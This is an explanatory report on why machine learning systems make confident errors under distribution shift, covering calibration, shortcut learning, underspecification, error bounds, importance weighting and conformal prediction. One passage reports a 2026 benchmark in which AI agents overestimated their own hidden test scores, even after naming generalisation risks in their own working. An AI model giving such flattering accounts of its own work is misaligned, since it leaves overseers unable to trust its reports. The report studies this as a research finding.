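# Overconfident errors under distribution shift: why machine learning systems can look reliable when they are not

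## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A machine learning system learns a task from examples. Developers give it inputs paired with correct answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses or recordings with transcripts, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers mostly match. They then test it on examples they held back. Good results on this test are evidence of how the system will perform later only if later cases are similar, and often they aren't. Hospitals buy new scanners, callers phone from noisy streets, and products reach users the developers didn't anticipate. Such a difference between the data at one stage of a system's life and the data at another is called *distribution shift*.

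Systems usually lose accuracy under distribution shift. If the wrong answers come with a warning, somebody can step in. An *overconfident error* is harder to catch because it is a wrong answer to which the system assigns a high probability of being right. A *silent failure* occurs when such errors accumulate without triggering a warning in either the system or the monitoring around it.

### The 2016 statement

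In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed this among five practical research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their running example is a fictional cleaning robot. It might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well on factory floors, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. Their real example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy ones while often reporting high confidence in its wrong transcriptions. They ran no experiment to show this, but some of them had seen it happen while training speech systems.

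More generally, they wrote, when the data change, machine learning systems may not only do badly but also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". "Assume" is used loosely here, since a speech recogniser doesn't assume anything. They had seen the probability that the recogniser outputs with its transcription stay high when the transcription was wrong.

They warned that a medical classifier could make a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect, and that a language model could produce offensive text while confidently rating it as harmless. They also worried about systems that act, such as a program running a power grid, which might overload it after wrongly estimating with high confidence that some region is short of electricity. They added that safety checks often contain learned parts, such as the vision system that confirms a robot's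 route is clear, which may "fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data.

Amodei and colleagues set two aims for a model on new data. It should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. A model can meet the second aim without meeting the first. For example, a speech recogniser might fail to transcribe a word of noisy speech but give every noisy transcription a confidence near zero, so that a typist can take over. Amodei and colleagues add that even where accurate prediction is hopeless, a method for estimating the error rate could still succeed by outputting a large number. The second aim is hard because developers have plenty of correct answers during training but few or none once the system is in use, so they cannot simply check its outputs.

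A decade later, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the 2016 claim in far more capable systems. The researchers gave fourteen AI models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database engine. The models worked as agents, meaning that they planned, built and tested on their own for hours. They had example cases to develop against, and the researchers scored the finished work on both these and hidden cases. On the 21 tasks that allow the comparison, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable. The researchers also asked each model to forecast its hidden scores from the logs of its own runs. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points on average. Their 80% intervals should have contained the true score in four out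 of five runs, but did so in 55%. On the two tasks that required the work to transfer to new machines or new regions of the Earth, the agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33.

The researchers kept only tasks on which leading agents did poorly, so the numbers don't carry over to everyday engineering. Distribution shift also doesn't account for the whole drop, which was still 10.6 points where the example cases and the hidden cases came from the same source, compared with 23.8 points where they differed by design. But these caveats don't easily explain why forecasts overshot by as much in the half of the runs where the agent had named, in its working, a risk that the solution would not generalise as they did in the rest.

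### Three distributions

Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the distribution a model learns from and $p^*$ for the "test distribution", meaning the data it receives once deployed. Most machine learning papers instead use "test" for the held-back cases that developers use to score a system before release. The two meanings are easy to confuse here, because the typical failure is a system that does well on the held-back cases and badly in deployment. This report therefore uses three separate terms. The *training distribution* is the population of inputs and correct answers that supplied the training data. The *evaluation distribution* is the population that supplied the test cases. The *deployment distribution* is the population of cases the system receives in real use.

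Suppose a hospital trains a model on five years of its own scans, tests it on other scans from the same five years, and then deploys it at a rural clinic. The hospital has run an *in-distribution test*, because the training and evaluation data come from the same distribution. The shift occurs between evaluation and deployment, and the hospital has not tested the model on the clinic's scans. Developers get this arrangement by default because they usually make a test set by shuffling the available data and splitting it at random.

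*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems in use, argues that the deployment distribution "defines the population to which the evaluation claim applies". On this view, the clinic is part of what an accuracy claim has to cover, rather than an extra challenge that a good model should survive. The claim "this model is 95% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies on whom and under what conditions. The paper gives the example of automated driving, where tests on particular roads in particular weather support a claim about those roads and that weather, and extending the claim takes more evidence.

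### What can change

A distribution over inputs $x$ and their correct answers $y$ can be written as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x|y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the right answer for a given input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model saw no cartoons during training.

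In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers, $p(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same on an X-ray in both months, but more patients have pneumonia in January.

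Label shift alone can produce overconfident errors. For example, a sign on the X-ray might be ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a patient with that sign has about a 1% chance of pneumonia, so "healthy" with 99% confidence is correct. If the prevalence rises to 5%, the chance is about 34%. A model that still uses the August rate of 0.1% will keep predicting "healthy" with 99% confidence when the correct confidence is 66%.

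*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer $y$ for the same input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy shadows on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Another kind of shift, which matters for the example at the end of this section, is *sub-population shift*. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it as a change only in the proportions of a mixture of groups, from $\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(x,y)$ to $\sum_i \beta_i\,p_i(x,y)$. For example, a telephone service that expands into a new region may get more callers with one accent and fewer with another, though nobody's speech has changed. If the input reveals the group, this is also a covariate shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution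 Shift and AI Safety*, make a related distinction between shifts explained by a change in known groups and shifts that are hard to attribute to any particular group.

Covariate shift is convenient because the old answers remain valid, and one can correct for the new mix of examples by giving more weight to those that have become more common (*importance weighting*). But checking the assumption that $p(y|x)$ has stayed the same requires correct answers from the deployment distribution, which are missing. Amodei and colleagues called the assumption untestable and warned that relying on it could itself lead to silent failures.

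### Confidence, calibration and ranking

*Confidence* is the probability a system gives to its own answer. An image classifier that outputs "dog, 0.93" has a confidence of 93%; a chatbot may state its confidence in words. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ for its confidence, perfect calibration means

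$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability $\mathbb{P}$ on the left is taken over a distribution of cases, so the same model can be well calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another. Guo and colleagues' methods for repairing calibration assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

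The usual summary number is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the sizes of those differences, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 68% of them are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points.

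The vertical bars remove the direction of the error, which matters. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls overconfidence the worst case because it gives "a false sense of security"; underconfidence also misleads, but less dangerously. A model can have both faults, at different levels of confidence. Pooling also loses information. If one bin mixes cases where the model is slightly underconfident with cases where it is extremely overconfident, the errors partly cancel and the bin looks well calibrated.

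Overconfidence can also arise without a shift, and Guo and colleagues describe how ordinary training can produce it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the quantity it minimises by making the network more confident in those answers, so it keeps pushing confidence up. An overconfident error in deployment may therefore be due partly to the shift and partly to a fault that existed before it. Separating the two requires measuring calibration before and after the shift.

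Medical studies more often report the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk does not change it.

Models with similar AUCs can differ in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models that estimate the risk of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Their AUCs all fell between 0.81 and 0.84. Two of the models were well calibrated throughout, while one overestimated the risk in parts of the range and another underestimated it. A doctor who compared only the AUCs would miss these differences. *Calibration*, an article on clinical risk prediction,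 reports from systematic reviews that researchers assess calibration far less often than ranking. A model's AUC also depends on the mix of patients in the sample, as *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains. A lower AUC at a second hospital may therefore mean that the model does not work there, or only that the patients are harder to tell apart.

### How a failing system can look good

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when the cow is on a beach. In a toy experiment, they also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did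 well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass an in-distribution test, so even a larger test set could not distinguish them. The toy experiment does not measure confidence, but there is little reason to expect confidence to fall when a moon appears in a star's corner, because for a model that classifies by position, the cue is as clear as it was in training.

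Shortcuts are one reason a failing system can look good, and three separate things can hide the failure. For example, the earlier speech recogniser might be used in a call centre that sends any transcription below 80% confidence to a human typist.

A system's test data may resemble its training data but not the data it receives in real use. For example, if developers test a speech system on clean recordings but people call it from noisy trains, the published accuracy doesn't measure how well it handles those calls.

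The system's confidence may stay high even when its transcriptions are garbled. If it gives each garbled transcription a confidence score of 95%, a supervisor reading the output sees nothing odd about the scores.

The safeguard may not trigger. The typist then gets no more work than before, and a manager could take the short queue as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Safeguards that rely only on confidence don't trigger when confidence is high, but the faults have different remedies. Testing on noisy calls would have revealed the poor accuracy before launch, though it would not have made the confidence scores more accurate. With better calibrated confidence on noisy speech, the system would have sent the bad transcriptions to the typist even if nobody had tested for noise. Sending a random 1% of calls to the typist, regardless of confidence, would eventually have revealed the errors even if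 the other two faults remained.

### A worked example

A model is used on two kinds of cases, common and rare. It is right on 98% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones, and its average confidence is 97% on both. Common cases make up 95% of the developers' test but only 60% of real use. The two rows below describe the same model.

| | Common cases | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
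| Test | 95% | 96.1% | 97% | 0.9 points |
| Real use | 60% | 82.8% | 97% | 14.2 points |

The test accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%, and the accuracy in use is 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%. If every answer had a confidence of exactly 97%, all would fall into one bin and the ECE would equal the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the confidences vary around 97%, the ECE can be larger than this gap but never smaller.

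A confidence of 97% implies 30 errors per thousand cases. The system makes 39 in testing, which would worry few people. In real use it makes 172, and 160 of those are on rare cases.

The gap on the test is small because the calibration errors on common and rare cases nearly cancel. The model is underconfident by 1 point on common cases and overconfident by 37 points on rare ones, and the test has 19 common cases for every rare one. If one case in every 38 were rare, the errors would cancel exactly, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated on average while still being wrong on two in five rare cases.

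This is a sub-population shift between evaluation and deployment, and it would be hard to detect through monitoring. A dashboard that tracks average confidence would show 97% both before and after launch. If confidence also has the same distribution for common and rare cases, a rule that refers low-confidence answers to a human will refer the same share of cases as it did in testing, and among the rare cases it may catch no more errors than random referral would. The model got 20 of the 50 rare cases per thousand wrong in testing, but only someone who scored those cases separately would have noticed.

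## Mathematical results on confidence and test scores

The model in the worked example kept an average confidence of 97% on rare cases, although it got two in five of them wrong. Researchers have proved that, for a very common type of neural network, confidence rises once the input is far enough from the training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

A neural network classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

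$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. With two classes whose scores differ by $g$, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 0 gives 50% and a large gap gives nearly 100%.

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a classifier tends to 100% along almost every straight line leading away from the origin, the point where all input values are zero. The proof goes like this:

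1. As long as no unit switches between "pass on" and "zero", the network only multiplies and adds, so its scores are a linear function $f(x)=Vx+a$. The on-off patterns of the units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
2. Take an input $x$ and move outward along the points $\alpha x$ for growing $\alpha$. A straight line that leaves a flat-sided convex region never comes back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
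3. In that last region, the gap between the scores of classes $j$ and $k$ is $\alpha(V_j-V_k)\cdot x+(a_j-a_k)$. Unless two rows of $V$ are identical, which is very unlikely in a trained network, this gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$ for almost every direction.
4. One score therefore pulls away from all the others, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

If the gap between two classes is 0.4 at some point in the last region, and we ignore the constant $a$, the confidence there is 0.60. At ten times the distance, the gap is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. The confidence rises because the input values are larger, even though the input contains no more evidence for the answer.

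Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't fix this. A popular method, *temperature scaling*, divides all scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 would cut the gap of 4 to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, but an input twice as far away would bring the confidence back to 0.98. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a human also misses these inputs, because their confidence is high. Some classifiers don't have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

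The theorem describes a limit that real inputs often can't reach. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the line hits the edge of the permitted range, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Adding noise to a phone call also isn't the same as multiplying the signal by a large number. The theorem covers confidence but not error, so some of the confident answers far along the line may be correct. It doesn't establish how confident networks are on ordinary shifted inputs, which the experiments in the next section measure.

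Changes to the network can weaken the result. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the single value of each weight with a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values and averages the predictions. It proves that this stops confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%, even if only the last layer's weights are replaced. Confidence can still be too high, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, shows. The variance of the scores grows with the square of the distance from the training data, so their standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, as does the average score gap. The ratio of the two therefore levels off, and confidence can settle well above 50%. Adding infinitely many ReLU features makes the variance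 grow with the cube of the distance, and the model ends up maximally uncertain.

Many newer networks, including most language models, use *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies networks trained to predict numbers, in the theoretical limit of infinite width. A single layer normalisation keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Small real networks behaved as the theory predicts when fitted to a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it flattened out.

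If a classifier's scores are also bounded, the last two steps of the ReLU argument no longer follow. Confidence can still be high, because a score gap capped at 4 allows 98%. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues showed that networks with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data equally well but give unbounded outputs.

### Why training picks up shortcuts

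A picture of a cow on a beach has the same range of pixel values as a picture of a cow in a field, so it is not far from the training data in this sense. If a classifier gets it wrong, a more likely reason is that the classifier relies on the background.

When the animal is hard to make out, using the background makes sense because it adds information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why models do it even when the shape settles the answer. They defined a set of deliberately easy tasks. The reliable features determine the answer perfectly, a linear rule can separate the classes, and the background takes only two values, which match the answer most of the time during training. The classifier is

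$$h(x)=w_{\text{inv}}\cdot x_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}}+b,$$

where $x_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the shape, $x_{\text{sp}}$ for the background, and the sign of $h$ gives the answer. A classifier with $w_{\text{sp}}=0$ would ignore the background and make no errors. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that training misses it for two reasons.

One reason is geometric. Given unlimited time, the usual training method approaches the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In image data, the researchers observed that fitting more cases takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Fitting everything by shape is therefore expensive. It is cheaper to let the background handle the majority (cows on grass, camels on sand) and use shape only for the few exceptions. Let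 $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all cases by shape. Then, with the background coded as +1 or −1,

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2. A cow that scored 1 drops to −0.2 or lower, and the classifier labels it a camel.

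A score of −0.2 corresponds to 55% confidence in "camel". But on data that a linear rule can separate, ordinary training keeps enlarging the weights indefinitely. Once they have grown twentyfold, the same cow has a score of −4, and the confidence in "camel" is 98%. A familiar background behind the wrong animal is enough to cause this overconfident error, even if the image is not far from the training data.

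The other reason is that training is slow to undo early mistakes. Suppose the background matches the answer in 90% of the training cases. At the start, all cases affect the weights about equally, so the background weight grows about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight. The background's share then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

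To check this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built image sets in which an added feature, such as a coloured line, was unrelated to the answer. They then copied the images in which the feature matched the answer until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so it doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the sets with copies still relied more on the added feature than networks trained on the original sets.

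For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the researchers also proved the converse, that without either kind of skew the classifier doesn't rely on the background. Their theorems don't cover deep networks, and two papers from 2026 extend the theory only part of the way. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained to tell whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear rule can do. A linear shortcut in the data competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that, in a simplified model of training, a network learns a frequent and strong shortcut faster than the real feature early on.

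### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the training data doesn't always force the same shortcut on a model. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on an in-distribution test. Developers can't use the test to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

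The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the length of infection $D$. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and this rate is all that can be estimated from early data. A disease with $\beta=0.7$ per day and $D=2$ days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=0.25$ and $D=20$. Both pairs of values fit data from the first weeks equally well. But in the model, the first disease peaks with about 4.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%.

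Deep networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the usual test, average accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. The spread grew far less under some other shifts, such as changes in brightness, where it was 0.3 points. Among the fifty models, those that scored better on the usual test didn't reliably score better on the corrupted pictures.

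Identically trained models can also differ in calibration. The researchers compared in detail two of ten such models, which detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. The two models' calibration was nearly the same on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. A hospital with the fifth type could have received either model, and would have had no reason to prefer one based on the developers' own test.

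D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. Two versions with different random weights have the same in-distribution error, but a small shift can triple the error of one and barely affect the other. This shows only that such a shift can exist, because they designed it to target one particular version. The tests with retinal cameras and pixelated pictures are better evidence of what happens when nobody chooses the shift to target a model.

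### What a test score proves about another distribution

The best-known answer is an upper limit on the error in deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier $h$ from some class $\mathcal H$ of possible classifiers. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for its error on the training distribution and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error on the deployment distribution. Leaving out a term for sampling error,

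$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda.$$

The middle term, $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, measures the difference between training and deployment inputs using pairs of classifiers from the class. It is the largest difference, over all pairs, between how often the two classifiers disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The last term, $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, is the combined error of $h^*$ on the two distributions, where $h^*$ is the classifier in the class for which this sum is smallest.

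The proof uses the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. If $h$ is wrong on a deployed case, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in deployment. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. They can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong there, so their rate of disagreement on training inputs is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

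An in-distribution test estimates $\varepsilon_S(h)$. One can estimate the middle term from inputs without answers, for instance by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. But $\lambda$ includes $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, the error rate of $h^*$ in deployment, which can't be measured without correct answers for deployment inputs.

In an extreme case, the inputs stay the same but the right answer to every yes-or-no question flips. A model that made no errors in training is now always wrong. Its training error and the middle term are both 0, while $\lambda$ is 1, because any classifier answers each question wrongly either before or after the flip, but never both. The inequality still holds because $\lambda$, which is unmeasured, accounts for all of the error.

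The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If the class contains a classifier that perfectly separates training inputs from deployment inputs, and another that always answers "no", the two agree on every input in one set and disagree on every input in the other. The middle term is then 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. This can easily happen with very flexible networks, though their actual error may be small.

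Recent theory tightens the bound without removing $\lambda$. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) starts from a version of the bound in which the middle term depends on the particular model. It shows that a different training goal removes the need for a separate training-error term, leaving only $\lambda$, the difference in inputs and a small remainder. Suppose the best classifier in the class has an error of 4% and there is no shift. Then $\lambda$ is 8%, and the older guarantee adds 4% for training error, giving a total of 12%, while the new guarantee is about 8%.

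In another line of work, *testable learning with distribution shift*, the algorithm gets labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either rejects or returns a classifier with a guarantee on its error. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for some neural networks, with no assumptions about the deployment distribution. But the guarantee is relative, and in the standard definition that Stavropoulos sets out, an accepted classifier's deployment error can be as large as $\lambda$ plus the best achievable training error. The algorithm must also accept whenever the two input distributions are identical, so it would accept in the example with the flipped answers.

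*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a system that is trained only in calm conditions but may later face a crisis. If the calm data are consistent with more than one possible crisis, then in the worst case every learning method incurs a penalty that no amount of calm data can reduce.

### Reweighting the test

Stronger conclusions require an assumption about what has changed. Under covariate shift, the right answer for a given input stays the same, so a test score from one mix of inputs can be converted into an estimate for another. Write $p(x)$ for the evaluation distribution of inputs, $p^*(x)$ for the deployment distribution, and $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss on a case, which here is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

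$$\mathbb E_{\text{deploy}}[\ell]=\iint \ell(x,y)\,p(y|x)\,p^*(x)\,dy\,dx=\iint \ell(x,y)\,p(y|x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dy\,dx=\mathbb E_{\text{eval}}[w(x)\,\ell],$$

where $w(x)=p^*(x)/p(x)$ is the importance weight of a case.

In the worked example, common cases made up 95% of the test and 60% of real use, so their weight is 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. Rare cases went from 5% to 40%, so their weight is 8. In a test of 1,000 cases, the model gets 931 of the 950 common cases right and 30 of the 50 rare ones. The weighted number right is 0.63 × 931 + 8 × 30, or about 828 using the unrounded weight. Dividing by 1,000 gives the model's true accuracy in use, 82.8%, and the calculation requires no newly labelled cases.

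The price is precision. Each rare case now moves the estimate by 0.8 points. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{950\times 0.63^2+50\times 8^2}\approx 279,$$

so the 1,000 cases are worth about as much as 279 drawn from real use. If the test had contained only 5 rare cases, their weight would be 80 and the effective sample size about 31. With no rare cases in the test, there is nothing to reweight.

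Training can use the same weights. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound on how far the resulting classifier can fall short of the best one for deployment. The bound depends on the number of training cases, the complexity of the classifier and the Rényi divergence, a measure of how unevenly the weights are spread.

These results assume that $p(y|x)$ stays the same, which unlabelled data can't confirm. Two versions of real use could have exactly the same inputs but different correct answers. In the first, the correct answers are as they were in the test, and the model is right on 60% of the rare cases. In the second, the correct answers to the rare cases have changed so that the model gets all of them wrong. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence in both versions, so any check that uses only the inputs, answers and confidence must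 give the same result. The weighted estimate is 82.8% in both, but the true accuracy is 82.8% in the first and 58.8% in the second.

The same obstacle limits every estimate of accuracy made without labels, as discussed in a later section. But even a few labels help a lot. If we labeled twenty rare cases from real use, we would expect the model to get twelve right in the first version and none in the second.

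### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its developers want ranges that are right 90% of the time. They compute the size of the model's error for each of 99 patients it wasn't trained on. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, the range for each new patient is the model's answer plus or minus 3 days.

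The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even for a bad model, although its ranges will be wide. The guarantee requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the cases, including the new one, wouldn't change their joint probability.

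Distribution shift breaks the symmetry. The 90% coverage is also an average, which can hide large differences between groups. In the worked example, ranges that cover the truth for 94% of common cases and 14% of rare ones reach 90% overall with the test mix, but only 62% with the mix in real use.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured and corrected a loss of coverage under covariate shift. They used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, and created the shift by redrawing the test cases so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% of the time with it.

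Their fix is to use importance weights when ranking the held-out errors. Each error counts in proportion to $w(x)$, so errors on the kinds of cases that have become common have more influence on the width. With the true weights, coverage rose to 90.8%. The researchers also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p(x)$ of belonging to the shifted set, the weight is proportional to $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. Coverage with these estimated weights was 91.0%, but it varied more from split to split than it did without a shift because the effective sample size was smaller.

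When an input is so unfamiliar that it alone holds more than a tenth of the total weight, the method's 90% range becomes infinitely wide. This is useful because it makes the uncertainty obvious, whereas the ReLU network's confidence can be mistaken for knowledge.

But Tibshirani and colleagues created the shift themselves, so they knew it was a covariate shift, and their data had only five input variables. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the repair needs both the covariate shift assumption and accurate weights, which are hard to get for inputs with many dimensions. Without them, the loss of coverage is still limited if the shift is small. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that the loss is at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions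 give to any one event. If only the mix of common and rare cases changes, from 95:5 to 60:40, that distance is 35 points. The guarantee then drops from 90% to 55%, which is consistent with the 62% above but too low to be of much use to a doctor.

Other recent methods use larger prediction sets to reduce the risk of missing the correct answer. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own answers as stand-in labels for deployment data. They prove lower bounds on coverage when the inputs in each class shift by a bounded amount. In their image experiments, the method lost less coverage but produced larger sets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when the shift can take any form, unlabelled inputs aren't enough to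 certify the thresholds needed for reliable coverage of each class, so someone has to label a sample from deployment.

### When a shift does no harm

Some shifts cost nothing. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the model is right on input $x$. Under covariate shift, $a(x)$ doesn't change, and the accuracy in deployment is its average over the new inputs:

$$\text{accuracy}=\int a(x)\,p^*(x)\,dx.$$

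If the model is right on every input, $a(x)=1$ and its accuracy is 100% for every mix of inputs. Accuracy also stays the same across mixes for a model that is right 96% of the time on every kind of input, because the average of a constant is that constant.

A model can stay calibrated even when its accuracy falls. If its confidence equals $a(x)$ on every input, then 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, whichever inputs become more common. This holds only for covariate shift, because under a label shift, as in the pneumonia example, the right confidence for the same input changes.

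In the worked example, a model with this property would have 98% confidence on common cases and 60% on rare ones. Its average confidence would fall from 96.1% in testing to 82.8% in use, in step with its accuracy. A rule that refers answers with confidence below 80% to a human would catch every rare case. On the developers' test, this model and the overconfident one have the same accuracy, and their average confidence differs by 0.9 points.

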